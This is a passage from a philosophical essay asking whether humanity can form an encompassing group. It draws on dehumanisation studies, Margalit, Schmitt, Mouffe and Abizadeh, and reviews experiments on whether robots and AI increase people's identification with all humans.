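In both American samples that rated Arabs, at least half the raters placed Arabs no lower than Americans. The Hungarian result is more disturbing. Half of the respondents in a nationally representative sample put the Roma at least 20 points below Hungarians, even though nobody had just committed an atrocity.

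Violence widens the gap for a time. Two months before the Boston bombing, Americans rated Arabs 10.8 points below themselves. The gap rose to 15.6 points just after the attack and fell back to 10.1 within six months. It grew mostly because people rated Americans higher, although those who blamed Islamic terrorists for the attack did give Arabs lower scores. The weaker side in a conflict also dehumanises the stronger. *The Enemy as Animal* reports that Israelis and Palestinians dehumanised each other to a similar degree during the 2014 war in Gaza.

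The 130 Americans also divided a pool of visas among groups of immigrants, and split a 50-cent bonus between victims of the Boston bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen. Those who rated Arabs as less evolved gave Arabs fewer visas and the drone victims less of the money. The visa result held after Kteily and colleagues controlled for how coldly people felt towards Arabs, which suggests that the scale measures something besides dislike.

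It is less clear how literally to take the scores. The researchers got nearly the same results from 96 people who saw the picture without instructions. Johnson (2023), in a doctoral thesis, told some raters that the scale measured blatant dehumanisation, and this did not change their answers either. But when Johnson left the raters' own group off the list, groups that stood out from the others received lower scores, so ratings depend partly on which groups are listed together. The picture also mixes biology with culture, since one of the silhouettes carries a spear. A rater who puts Muslims at 75 may be making a crude judgement about customs or politics rather than claiming that Muslims belong to another species.

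### Does refusal by some people defeat the condition?

Margalit and Raz require only that others "generally" acknowledge a person as a member. When a group rejects somebody, his membership is in doubt, but they do not say that the group stops being a group. The Roma have long struggled for acceptance as fellow Hungarians, and nobody infers from this that Hungarians are not an encompassing group. If some people's refusal to recognise others disqualified humanity, it would disqualify most nations too.

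Some writers doubt that people who use dehumanising language really think their victims are not human. The philosopher Kate Manne argues in *Down Girl* (2017) that people are often cruel to others they see as all too human, as rivals, usurpers or traitors. The psychologist Harriet Over makes a related point about propaganda in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021). Rwandan broadcasters called the Tutsi cockroaches before the genocide of 1994, but they also accused them of plotting to enslave the Hutu, which only people could do. On this view, calling people animals is a way to degrade or threaten fellow humans, and the insult would lose much of its point if the speaker thought the target really was an animal.

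Manne and Over may be right about what goes on in the minds of perpetrators, but recognition is also a matter of how people treat one another. A slave whose owner privately knew that he was a man could still be bought and sold. In *The Ethics of Memory*, Margalit uses "radical evil" for acts that attack the foundation of morality itself, such as the Nazi killing of Jews and Roma as subhumans. In 1750, when the Atlantic slave trade was legal, or in 1942, it would have been hard to argue that people generally acknowledged one another as members of one family. Humanity now meets the condition of recognition much better, but some groups, such as the Roma, still receive much less recognition than others.

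### Respect without care

Compatriots may give each other more than full recognition as human beings. Margalit distinguishes "thick" relations, which depend on a shared past and connect relatives, friends, lovers and compatriots, from "thin" relations, in which two people may be connected only by being human. People owe each other care and loyalty in thick relations and respect in thin ones.

Margalit imagines a man who sees two people drowning and can save only one. If both are strangers, he has a strong reason to save somebody but no reason to prefer either. If one is his wife, both still have an equal moral claim to life, but Margalit thinks the man should save her because she is his wife. Being human gives the stranger a claim to rescue, but not a better claim than another person's, because the other person is human too.

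A thin relation is a poor match for the bond Margalit and Raz had in mind, in which members of a group see each other as "one of us". Margalit therefore asks whether humanity could develop thick relations and become what he calls an ethical community, held together by care and common memory. His example is the kulaks, the better-off peasants whom Stalin ordered his officials to "liquidate" in 1929. The tsarist government had created this class after the revolution of 1905 to gain loyal supporters among the peasants. Its members shared economic interests but did not form a community of memory, so no surviving group had any special reason to mourn them. If anyone ought to remember the kulaks, it may have to be humanity at large.

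Margalit thinks humanity is not too large for its members to care about one another. People can care about somebody they have never met, as a child may care about a mother he has never seen. They can also fail to care about a person lying in front of them, as the priest and the Levite do in the parable of the Good Samaritan. Care, like membership of an encompassing group, depends on belonging rather than achievement. People already imagine their nation as an extended family, most of whom they will never meet, and in principle they could imagine the whole "family of man" in the same way.

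Margalit finds two older versions of this hope in religion. Christians have aimed at a community of love that includes everybody and rests on the memory of the crucifixion. Jews, as he reads their tradition, have a duty to care for one another now and owe everyone else the respect due to people whom God created in his image, while a universal community of care must wait until the messianic age. Margalit's own view is closer to the Jewish one. He argues that a universal ethical community is logically possible, even though it would have nobody outside it, but he thinks it would be very hard to create. In the meantime he would settle for a moral community, whose members respect each other. On this account, people now mostly recognise that they owe one another respect, but they do not see themselves as belonging together.

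### Identifying with all humanity

Some people feel that they belong with everybody else. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* cites research suggesting that the quality most often shared by people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust was a sense "of belonging to one human family". The psychologists Alfred Adler and Abraham Maslow had earlier thought that fully mature people care about all humanity, not only their own groups.

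*All Humanity Is My Ingroup* (McFarland, Webb and Brown, 2012) introduces the Identification With All Humanity scale, a questionnaire with nine questions, such as how close respondents feel to a group, how often they use the word "we" for it, and how much they care when bad things happen to its members. Respondents answer each question about people in their community, about Americans, and about people all over the world. Researchers can then separate people's feelings for humanity from a general readiness to feel attached to groups.

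As The Psychologist reported, the team tested the scale in ten studies. People with high scores cared more about human rights abroad, knew more about humanitarian problems and were readier to give money for international relief. They also came closer to valuing foreigners' lives as much as Americans' lives. Empathy and a lack of prejudice did not fully account for these results. Bassett and Cleveland's *Identification With All Humanity, Support for Refugees and for Extreme Counter-Terrorism Measures* reports two further studies in the United States. In both, people who identified more with humanity were more willing to support refugees. In the first, an online survey of 202 people, they were also less willing to support extreme measures against terrorism.

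The scale may owe much of this success to questions about care rather than identity. Reysen and Hackett (2016), in *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity*, analysed three samples and found that the questions fall into two clusters, one about helping, responsibility and loyalty and the other about identification with the group. The helping cluster was largely responsible for the scale's links with other attitudes. A woman can therefore score well because a famine abroad upsets her, even if she hardly ever thinks of herself as a human being. Her concern is weak evidence that being human is part of how she sees herself.

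*Beyond WEIRD societies* (Hamer, Penczek and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison between countries, with answers from 9,807 students in 45 countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the kind of society that supplies most participants in psychological research.) Each student answered eight of the scale's questions about one group, which was called "all humanity", "people all over the world" or "citizens of the world". The differences between countries were fairly small. For all three labels, students in African and South-East Asian countries identified most strongly with the group, and students in Eastern Europe and the German-speaking region had some of the lowest scores. India, South Africa and Ghana had the highest scores.

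The researchers had predicted that people would identify less with humanity in countries with traditional values or strong loyalty to family and other close groups, because such cultures draw sharper lines between insiders and outsiders. But identification was stronger in those countries. It was also stronger in countries that were less globalised or had a lower quality of life. If trade, travel and international media were making people feel like members of one group, we would expect identification to be stronger in more globalised countries. The samples consisted of students, more than two-thirds of them women, so the results may not represent whole populations. Still, they do not support the idea that a sense of common humanity grows out of the global professional culture that surgeons and mathematicians share.

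Because each student answered about a single worldwide group, the study does not show whether people feel closer to humanity or to their country. Hamer and colleagues report that in the World Values Survey, most people in all of the 58 countries except Morocco, Russia and Egypt agreed that they saw themselves as world citizens. But a person can agree with that and still feel much more strongly about being Brazilian. In the 1990s the survey asked people to choose the geographical group they belonged to first of all. The political scientist Pippa Norris found that about 47 per cent chose their town or region, 38 per cent their country and 15 per cent their continent or the world. More recent rounds let people rate their closeness to each of these separately, and more people still say they are close to their country than to the world. Being human therefore matters to most people, but less than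 the particular place they are from.

### What "human" tells people about each other

Besides closeness, Margalit and Raz require that membership have a high social profile, so that people use it to place one another. Being human does not have one, because everyone people meet is human. A witness who tells the police only that the thief was human has not helped them. People who meet a new neighbour may want to know where she comes from, what work she does and perhaps what religion she follows, but they don't ask whether she is human, since the answer could not help them understand why she fasts in Ramadan or refuses to discuss money.

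In the Twenty Statements Test, which the sociologists Manford Kuhn and Thomas McPartland introduced in 1954, a person answers "Who am I?" twenty times. Most people list family roles, jobs, religions and character traits. A few write that they are a human being, and a coding scheme that McPartland later helped devise classes such answers as too general to tell one person from another.

Margalit's comments on the Holocaust memorial in Berlin show how little the word "human" can convey about people, even where their humanity is at stake. Someone had proposed inscribing the memorial with the commandment against killing, in Hebrew, which would have made it a monument by humanity and for humanity. Margalit objects partly because Germans are a party to this memory and cannot act on behalf of everyone. He also thinks it wrong to present the victims merely as human beings, since many of them, especially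 in Eastern Europe, would have called themselves Jews. Affirming only the humanity that the Nazis had denied them would have left out much of who they were.

Humanity thus fails the condition because all of a person's acquaintances are human, so being human does not distinguish some of them from others. The fiction-reading public fails it for almost the opposite reason, since people cannot easily tell which of their acquaintances read novels.

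Being human can be important to people without their noticing it. Someone who rarely thinks about it might still lose more if others denied his humanity than if they denied his nationality. In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood made a medallion for the British campaign against the slave trade, showing a kneeling man in chains and the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" In 1968 striking refuse workers in Memphis, nearly all of them black, marched with placards that read "I am a man". "Man" here also meant an adult, as opposed to "boy", which white people often called black men. In both cases being human had a very high social profile because other people were treating the men as less than human.

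These examples show that being human can be central to a person's identity, but not that humanity meets every condition. For humanity, the conditions of recognition and high social profile conflict, because the word "human" sorts people only when some of them refuse to recognise others as human. A nation does not have this problem, since the Irish can all accept one another as Irish and still differ visibly from the French.

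A defender of humanity's claim could reply that a high social profile matters only because of what it does for people, and that humanity already gives most people a sense of belonging so secure that they may seldom notice it. This is a reasonable case that membership of humanity is important to people's well-being. But members of an encompassing group also explain their own actions and tastes by their membership, and people only occasionally do this with being human. They do say "I'm only human" to excuse a mistake, but this explains a weakness everybody has, not a taste or habit of their own. People may also have to tick a box on a website to confirm that they are human, but the box is there because some visitors are software.

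## Can a group have an identity if nobody is outside it?

Humanity includes every living person, so it has no outsiders. Some political theorists think this alone rules out a human identity, because a group can be a "we" only by contrast with a "they", usually called the Other. They think a group cannot exist without outsiders, much as an only child cannot be a sister, which is a stronger claim than that outsiders help a group feel united. If they are right, humanity could not be an encompassing group even if everybody spoke one language, kept the same holidays and felt close to everyone else.

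### Why a "we" might need a "they"

One argument for this claim goes back to Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Hegel held that a person becomes fully conscious of himself as a self only when another self recognises him, and that he must recognise the other in return. In his story of the master and the servant, two people fight for recognition until one gives in for fear of death. The servant now acknowledges the master, but this acknowledgement is not worth much to the master because he regards the servant as little more than a tool. Hegel thought of states as individuals too. He told his students that an individual always excludes something, so even a league of states formed to keep the peace would create an enemy for itself.

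The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor puts more weight on conversation. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) he argues that people learn the languages in which they understand themselves, including those of art, gesture and love, from parents, friends and others who matter to them. They keep working out who they are through dialogue and sometimes argument with these people, even after some of them have died, as when a son still argues in his head with his dead father. If a people likewise comes to know itself by dealing with other peoples, humanity would struggle to do so, because there is no other people outside it.

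The German jurist Carl Schmitt (2007) treats the outsider as a possible enemy in *The Concept of the Political*, whose main version he published in 1932, the year before he joined the Nazi Party. He argues that a people exists politically only if it can decide for itself who its enemy is and, in the extreme case, fight him. A people that lets somebody else decide has lost its political freedom. Since a political people needs a possible enemy, each state implies at least one other, and Schmitt calls the political world a "pluriverse". Humanity cannot wage war, he writes, because it "has no enemy, at least not on this planet". Enemies are still human, so the word "human" cannot distinguish the two sides. Schmitt thinks a government that claims to fight for humanity is taking a word that belongs to everyone in order to deny it to its opponents, which may make the war more inhuman. If humanity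 were united only by economics and traffic, he writes, it would be no more of a community than the tenants of a building, the customers of a gas company or the passengers on a bus.

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe adapts much of Schmitt's argument for democratic purposes. She wants citizens to treat their opponents as adversaries with a right to fight for their views, rather than as enemies to destroy, but she still thinks there must be two sides. *Community Beyond Hegemony?* (Morozov 2019) quotes her as saying that politics always involves "the creation of an 'us' by the determination of a 'them'". According to Electra's *Agonistic democracy and populism*, she rejects the goal of a consensus that excludes nobody, since it would amount to a "we" without a "they". A review of her book *Agonistics* in Public Seminar (2016) explains that although nationalists present their boundary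 as a fact of nature, she regards every such boundary as contingent, meaning that people could draw it elsewhere.

Mouffe also draws on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that a word gets its meaning from its differences from other words, so what it excludes helps define it. Theorists call what is excluded the word's "constitutive outside". Mouffe thinks political identities are also partly defined by what they exclude.

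### Abizadeh's reply

In *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?* (2005), the political theorist Arash Abizadeh accepts that identity presupposes difference but denies that the difference has to be from people outside the group.

Abizadeh thinks anyone who applies Hegel's and Taylor's arguments to groups commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. A violinist needs other musicians to play a string quartet, but it does not follow that the quartet needs another quartet. Similarly, a person may need other people to recognise him and talk with him, but a group already contains other people. Its members can recognise one another as belonging to it and argue among themselves about what it stands for.

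Outsiders' opinions matter to a group that has outsiders, but this does not show that a group without any would lack something. Kosovo's government has spent years asking other states to recognise the country, even though Kosovars already recognise one another. It needs that recognition because other states exist and can keep Kosovo out of international organisations.

An Other need not be a separate group. Morozov reports that Abizadeh distinguishes an Other that shares no parts with a group from one that overlaps with it, one that lies wholly inside it and one that contains it. For Wales, examples are France, the Catholic Church, Cardiff and the United Kingdom, respectively. Among groups of people, humanity can have only Others that lie inside it, such as Wales. For Abizadeh, this is enough for humanity to have an identity, because the whole still differs from each of its parts. What a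 Welsh woman owes people as a fellow Welsh person may differ from what she owes them as a fellow human being.

Against Schmitt, Abizadeh distinguishes internal from external sovereignty. Internal sovereignty is the highest authority over the people in a territory. External sovereignty is independence from other states, including the power to make war on them, and only it requires other states to exist. A world government could collect taxes and run courts without having a foreign ministry. Taiwan shows that the two can already exist separately to some extent, since its government rules the island although only about a dozen states formally recognise it. Abizadeh blames two modern ideologies for hiding the distinction, the doctrine that sovereignty cannot be divided and nationalism, which ties a people's identity to having a sovereign state and so makes that identity seem to require foreigners.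 He regards these connections as historically contingent. He also thinks Schmitt treats the possibility of enmity as a necessity, when another group might just as well help one's own to survive.

Schmitt could reply that a world without enemies would have administration but no politics. He argues that if conflict between human groups, including civil war, became inconceivable, no state would remain, only things such as culture, law, art and entertainment. But a world government whose subjects might still rebel would not meet this demanding condition, and Schmitt notes that states since ancient Greece and Rome have had ways of declaring people inside their borders to be enemies.

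His list of what would survive includes culture. An encompassing group needs a pervasive culture, but it does not need to be able to make war. Schmitt's argument therefore leaves room for humanity to be an encompassing group and rules out only its being a political one. The Russian-born philosopher Alexandre Kojève, whose lectures in Paris in the 1930s shaped how French thinkers read Hegel, made a similar concession. According to *What Is the Other of Europe?* (Prozorov, 2014), Kojève thought that art, love and play could continue indefinitely after the struggle for recognition had ended. After visiting Japan, he compared this kind of life to the tea ceremony and Noh theatre, which he considered highly disciplined but empty of historical meaning. Few people who practise them would probably agree.

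Abizadeh objects that Mouffe confuses difference with an excluded Other. Derrida may be right that every word depends on contrasts with other words for its meaning, but most of those contrasts, such as the one between "odd" and "even", involve no hostility. "Human" likewise gets its meaning from contrasts with "animal", "god" and "machine", which don't require that any person be excluded or that humans be hostile to anything non-human.

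Morozov defends Mouffe and Ernesto Laclau, the Argentine theorist with whom she developed her view. He grants that Abizadeh may have an answer to Taylor, but thinks Abizadeh misunderstands Mouffe by assuming that communities exclude individuals, when on her view they exclude political positions. Following Laclau, he holds that a mere difference cannot mark where a community ends, and that only something that threatens the community can. A domestic opponent is therefore outside the political community even if he lives in the same street. Morozov adds that full membership of an inclusive democracy does not protect anyone from being treated as an enemy. His example is Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom London police shot dead in July 2005 because they mistook him for a terrorist.

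This reply saves Mouffe's view at some cost. If a community excludes only positions, then every person alive can belong to humanity while humanity defines itself against slavery or genocide. Lawyers for centuries called pirates the enemies of all mankind without doubting that pirates were human. Morozov and Schmitt do make a good practical point that people who defend an excluded position may soon be treated as less than members. Morozov thinks a cosmopolitan identity would hide an exclusion more radical than any that nations practise. Sabet (2021) argues more hopefully in *Universal Solidarity and the Particular* that a warm attachment to all people would make us more attentive to their differences, as we are with those we love. Either could be right about how people would behave, but an identity can be dangerous and still be possible, and Abizadeh has the better argument about whether humanity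 can have one.

### Defining humanity against its past

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, faces a harder version of the problem than Abizadeh does, because he thinks of a state as a kind of person that itself needs recognition. He expects a world state to emerge, and guesses that this will happen within one or two centuries. He argues that as weapons become more destructive, weak states and individuals who want to be treated as equals can do more damage, until even the great powers find it safer to accept a common authority. Hegel expected the struggle for recognition to unite individuals into states and stop there, but Wendt expects it to unite the states as well. He then has to ask, "Who, in short, recognizes the world state?"

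Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that a world state cannot be inevitable, because human free will has power over almost everything except death. But Wendt's question about recognition arises even if a world state is only possible.

Part of Wendt's answer resembles Abizadeh's. A world state and the people and nations inside it would recognise each other, as states and their citizens already do. But existing states also have foreigners to contrast themselves with. Wendt suggests that a world state could instead define itself against the past, in particular the wars of the age of anarchy, international relations scholars' term for a world without a common government. He points out that Germany today understands itself partly by its difference from the Nazi state. Wendt admits that the past cannot literally recognise anybody, but he thinks the stories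 people tell about what they used to be can serve the same purpose.

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver had already written that the European Union's Other was Europe's own past, which Europeans must not allow to become their future. Prozorov replies that people cannot reject a past without also rejecting somebody who embodies it now. He reads NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 as an attack on a Serbian government that stood for the violent nationalism Europeans believed they had left behind. He also cites the Finnish scholar Pertti Joenniemi, who argues that Europeans began to draw sharper lines against their neighbours because overcoming their past had made them feel morally superior. Prozorov predicts that a world state would treat its opponents as remnants of the old anarchy.

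These examples show that the danger is real, but Prozorov, relying on Kojève, thinks it is unavoidable. In Kojève's version of Hegel, people make history only by destroying part of the world as it is. A slave does not free himself by rejecting the idea of slavery, because there is a master in the way. This describes slave revolts well, but people can leave other pasts behind without an opponent. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared that smallpox, which had killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, no longer existed. Vaccinators had sometimes met resistance and used force. But nobody today represents smallpox, and people can still take pride in belonging to the species that got rid of it.

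A different objection seems to me more serious for humanity. Bahar Rumelili, whom Morozov quotes with approval, points out that a group can define itself against its past only if the group already exists and its members share a past. Margalit doubts that humanity has one. People would also disagree about which past to reject. Wendt himself notes that in 1945 most of the world's people lived in empires that did not recognise them as full subjects. Their grandchildren may want to leave behind rule by a distant authority, and a world state could look to them like its return.

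But Wendt may not need the past at all. Prozorov observes that if everyone in the world state recognised everyone else as an equal, as Wendt imagines, the struggle for recognition would be over and the state would not need an Other. A shared past might still make people think of themselves as human more often, but humanity could have an identity without it.

### Which features need outsiders?

Margalit and Raz never say that an encompassing group must have outsiders. In a world of many peoples, the question did not come up. Some of the cultural features they expect of a nation, such as a "distinctive" architecture, are comparative, because a style can be distinctive only if there are other styles. But a group can qualify without such features.

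When the British explorer John Ross met the Inuit of north-west Greenland in 1818, he reported that they had thought they were the only people in the world. Even if he misunderstood them, we can imagine a people in this position. Such a people would have a language, ways of hunting, rules about marriage and stories about the dead. Their children would learn all this from the adults, and nobody would have to earn a place among them. The Inuit Ross met were too few to count as an anonymous group, but a people of ten million could be equally alone. A group therefore doesn't need outsiders to have a pervasive culture, to have members who grow up in it, to have unearned membership or to be anonymous.

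Mutual recognition is a little less clear. Margalit and Raz describe membership as a matter of acknowledgement "by others generally, and by other members specifically". The word "generally" suggests that outsiders' views count, and in practice they often do. If neighbours of every background regard a family as Armenian, the family will find it hard to be anything else. But if a group has no outsiders, "others generally" and "other members" are the same people, so the condition is easier to meet.

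Recognising somebody as human can mean something even if recognition requires that one could have refused it, because there is a standard for being human that something could fail to meet. A walker who sees a shape on a distant hillside may wonder whether it is a person or a scarecrow. Once she sees that it is a person, she will expect it to be able to speak, to feel the cold and perhaps to need help.

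The requirement that membership have a high social profile depends most on outsiders, and being human is a weak social marker because everybody is human. But the outsiders don't have to live nearby. In a village where everyone is Japanese, being Japanese doesn't distinguish anyone from their neighbours, but it may still matter a great deal to them because they know that other countries exist. Being human could likewise gain a higher profile if people knew of another kind of being and compared themselves with it.

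Margalit and Raz also say that membership should lead others to form expectations about what a person is like. Being human creates many such expectations, as the walker's case shows. So humanity can meet part of this condition without outsiders, and the part it cannot meet is a matter of degree.

Some of the disagreement about the Other comes from confusing an identity's existence with its salience, which is how readily it comes to mind and guides behaviour. Everyone in a remote valley may have the same accent without noticing it until a stranger arrives. Schmitt and Mouffe are most persuasive when read as describing what rouses people to act together, but an enemy is not the only thing that can do this. If the bus in Schmitt's example got stuck in a snowdrift overnight, the passengers might well share food, decide things together and remember one another for years. For an encompassing group,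 however, existence and salience are not wholly separate, because a group whose identity hardly ever came to anyone's mind would be a weak case of one even if it had all the other features.

### A claim needs someone to bind

A group can exist without outsiders, but a claim to govern itself has to be a claim against somebody. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in 1913 that when one party has a claim, another has a corresponding duty. A castaway alone on an island may depend on his hut for his life, but nobody has a duty to stay out of it until somebody else lands there. Humanity has been in a similar position for most of history. Gods aside, nobody else could have ruled it, so a right to govern itself would have had no outsider to bind. Earthquakes and plagues have limited what people could do, but they have not governed anyone and cannot have duties.

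Self-government could still have had value before there was a rival, because only the right to decide on it requires someone to respect that right. The castaway, likewise, had an interest in keeping his hut all along.

Humanity could also hold a claim against some of its own members. If one general or one company seized power over the whole world, the ruler would be human, but humanity would not be governing itself. Schmitt asked in 1932 who would hold the "frightening power" of a worldwide economic and technical organisation, and he dismissed the idea that such a system would run itself. But a claim against a human usurper is like a people's claim against a domestic tyrant, which is a claim to a share in ruling themselves and need not involve a foreign power. The right that Margalit and Raz defend concerns whether a group should be politically independent, a question that arises only when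 there is something for the group to be independent of.

People can agree on a duty before anyone is able to break it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited states from claiming the Moon as territory, two years before anybody walked on it. But the treaty bound states that already existed, whereas until recently there was no potential non-human ruler to bind. People could say at most that if such a ruler ever appeared, it ought to leave humanity to govern itself.

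The duty need not fall only on the ruler. The inhabitants of a besieged city have a complaint against an officer who opens the gates as well as against the army outside. Similarly, if some people could hand over power to something that is not human, everyone else could hold them to a duty not to do so without consent, even if the new ruler were incapable of having duties.

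## Does AI make people identify more with humanity?

Machines that hold conversations, write reports and diagnose illnesses give people something nonhuman to compare themselves with. This could raise the social profile of being human, which would bring humanity closer to meeting a condition for being an encompassing group that it now fails. Psychologists had theoretical reasons to expect this effect, but the several teams that have tested for it since 2020 have found conflicting results.

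### Redrawing the boundary

People favour their own group even when membership means almost nothing. In the early 1970s the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided strangers into two groups, sometimes by tossing a coin, and people still gave more money to members of their own group. If group boundaries are so easy to draw, they might also be easy to redraw. The American psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio built this idea into the common in-group identity model, which holds that people become less prejudiced against outsiders once they see them as fellow members of a larger group.

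In an experiment published in 1989, Gaertner, Dovidio and two colleagues formed pairs of three-person teams, then led the six people in each pair to think of themselves as two teams, one group or separate individuals. People favoured their old teammates less when they thought of themselves as one group or as individuals than when they thought of themselves as two teams. The one-group people did so because they had come to like the other team more, and the individuals because they had come to like their own teammates less. Prejudice can therefore shrink without people thinking any better of outsiders.

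Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, applied the model to robots. They expected that thinking about robots would make the differences between human groups look small. Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, and Latinos and Asians may eat different food, but unlike robots they are all made of flesh and blood and need to eat. They call a feeling of closeness with all other humans "panhumanism", and they predicted that robots would increase it and so reduce prejudice. An older theory of group conflict leads to the opposite prediction, because locals and immigrants who lose work to machines may end up competing for the remaining jobs.

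### How different would AI have to seem?

John Turner, who had developed social identity theory with Tajfel, proposed a rule for predicting which group people will have in mind in *Rediscovering the Social Group* (1987), which he wrote with four colleagues. People are more likely to see a set of individuals as one group if it has a high meta-contrast ratio, which is the average difference they perceive between members and outsiders divided by the average difference they perceive among members.

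In a hypothetical world of two large nations with equal populations, people think that two compatriots differ by 2 on some scale, on average, and that two people from different nations differ by 4. Each nation then has a ratio of 4/2 = 2. Half of all pairs of people are compatriots and half are not, so the average difference between two humans is 3. Humanity has no ratio yet, because there is nobody outside it to compare its members with.

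If people start comparing themselves with an AI that seems to differ from humans by 9, the species has a ratio of 9 divided by 3, which is 3. This is higher than the nations' ratio of 2, so people should think of themselves as humans first. If the AI seems to differ by only 4, no more than a foreigner does, the species has a ratio of 1.33, and people should go on thinking of themselves as members of their nations. The two ratios are equal when the AI seems to differ by 6. On this account, AI can unite people without threatening anybody, as long as it seems different enough. An AI that seems more like a person should do less to unite them.

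The example assumes that people compare their nation only with the other nation. But someone thinking about AI may also notice how much it differs from her compatriots, which makes her nation stand out more too. If she gives AI and foreigners equal weight as outsiders, an AI that seems 9 away raises the nation's ratio to 3.25, above humanity's.

| How far AI seems from humans | Ratio for the species | Ratio for a nation, compared only with the other nation | Ratio for a nation, compared equally with the other nation and AI |
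|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 2 | 4.75 |

In that case, AI has to seem more than 12 away, over three times as different as a foreigner, before people identify with humanity rather than their nation. Turner also thought that people more readily adopt identities they are used to, and flags, anthems and school lessons keep national identities in use.

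Wang and Peng (2023) argue in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* that an out-group must be similar enough to the in-group, as well as different from it, for the comparison to make sense. Berkeley's American football team, for example, measures itself against Stanford's football team, not its baseball team. A boulder differs from people far more than any chatbot does, but it doesn't make them feel more human because it isn't comparable with them. AI is comparable because it does things that people do, such as translating and giving advice. It should therefore unite people best if it does human things while seeming quite unlike a human.

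### A group that may be too large

Even if AI brings being human to mind, people may not find it a satisfying identity. In her 1991 theory of optimal distinctiveness, the psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued that people want both to belong and to be different from others, so they become most attached to groups that are large enough to satisfy the first wish and exclusive enough to satisfy the second. Two Norwegians who would ignore each other in Oslo may be delighted to meet in a village in Laos, where being Norwegian sets them apart.

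According to Brewer's theory, humanity should be the hardest group to identify with, because belonging to it sets nobody apart from anybody else. This fits the survey finding that more people feel close to their country than to the world. AI could make people identify more with humanity if they dealt with it as they deal with colleagues and neighbours. In an office where half the staff were machines, being human would distinguish a person from the other half. But she would still share it with eight billion others, so her nation, faith or football club would probably better satisfy her wish to stand out.

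Turner's ratio is about which identity comes to mind in a given situation, and a brief reminder can change that. The wish to stand out, one of the two wishes in Brewer's theory, affects which groups people stay attached to for years. Experiments that last a few minutes can therefore test Turner's idea much better than Brewer's.

### Six studies of robot workers

Jackson and colleagues published their six studies in January 2020. They recruited people online and analysed answers from 3,022 of them, although their abstract gives a total of 3,312.

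They began with a survey of 181 people, who rated how anxious they felt about robots, immigrants, and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation. Those who were more anxious about robots tended to be slightly less anxious about the human groups (a correlation of −0.18), less likely to refuse them as neighbours (−0.16), and less resentful of immigrants (−0.25). When the researchers controlled for politics, age and gender, they also subtracted each person's average answer from their other answers, to allow for people who give high ratings to everything. This adjustment makes a negative link more likely, because anyone who scores above their own average on one question must score below it on others.

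Other researchers have not found the same pattern. Also in 2020, Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz reported from surveys in the United States and Europe that people who worried more about automation had more negative views of immigrants. In an abstract in *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a European Association of Social Psychology meeting, Ladak and colleagues reported that bias against AI had little or no connection with other prejudices among the 2,129 people they studied. So people who are hostile to machines do not seem to be reliably more or less hostile to other people.

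In one of Jackson and colleagues' experiments, 323 people read a news article headed either "Robots: Here to Stay?" or "Robots: Just a Fad?" Those who read that robots were taking over human jobs refused an average of 0.38 of the four groups as neighbours, compared with 0.59 among the others. They also felt less anxious about these groups. Both differences were 0.22 standard deviations (d = 0.22) and only just reached statistical significance. A smaller effect on resentment of immigrants (d = 0.19) was not statistically significant. There was no neutral article, so the experiment cannot show whether the article about robots taking jobs made people more tolerant or the reassuring one made them less so.

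In the next experiment, which did not use an article, the researchers asked 599 people how they would feel, from 1 to 100, about members of the same four groups as their child's spouse, their boss, a politician, their surgeon or their country's military commander. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role, and they rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on average than the other half did. The difference is clear, but it may have little to do with feeling close to humanity. After imagining a robot in these roles, people may rate an immigrant higher simply by comparison. Johnson's thesis on the evolution picture likewise found that people's ratings of a group depend partly on which other groups are on the list.

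In the most convincing experiment, 729 people played the treasurer of a future community and divided an imaginary $3,000 in bonuses among 30 workers, whose photographs and jobs they saw one at a time. When all the workers were human, Black workers received $4.67 less than White workers on average. When robots also lived and worked in the community, the gap was $1.29. The gap between Asian and White workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance. Among White participants, minority workers received $4.37 less than White workers when there were no robots and $1.50 less when there were. The researchers had not asked participants how they felt about other people, so participants would have found it harder to guess what result the researchers hoped for. The gaps are small, however, compared with the average bonus of $100.

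The last two studies tested whether panhumanism explains the effect. In one, 583 people wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, a time they had felt very anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted 13 labels, one of which was "you", into two boxes, and the researchers counted the groups each person put in the same box as "you". Those who wrote about robots included one more group on average, but they were no less prejudiced than the others on any of the three measures. Jackson and colleagues point out that people who included more groups were less prejudiced, and they treat this as an indirect effect of robots. They suspect that the sorting task distracted people and hid the overall effect, or that the result was a fluke.

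The sorting task is also a doubtful measure of closeness to all humans, because no label referred to people living in other countries. The labels included African Americans, Hispanics, Asian Americans, Christians, Jews, Muslims, and left-wing and right-wing extremists. Someone who put all of them in his own box might have been thinking of the United States as much as of humanity.

The final study used a better measure, in which people show how close they feel to humanity by choosing among pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees. Of its 607 participants, 222 were White, 173 were Black and 153 were Hispanic. The robot group read that robots might marry people and run for office within a decade. They felt closer to humanity than the comparison group did, by 0.65 of a step on the six-step measure, and rated human out-groups 5.2 points higher out of 100. The effects were similar for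 all three ethnic groups. But the text about robots ended by asking readers to "consider how you might feel about other humans", which is almost a request for a warm answer. The comparison group read that "people differ in who they want as leaders", which may have had the opposite effect.

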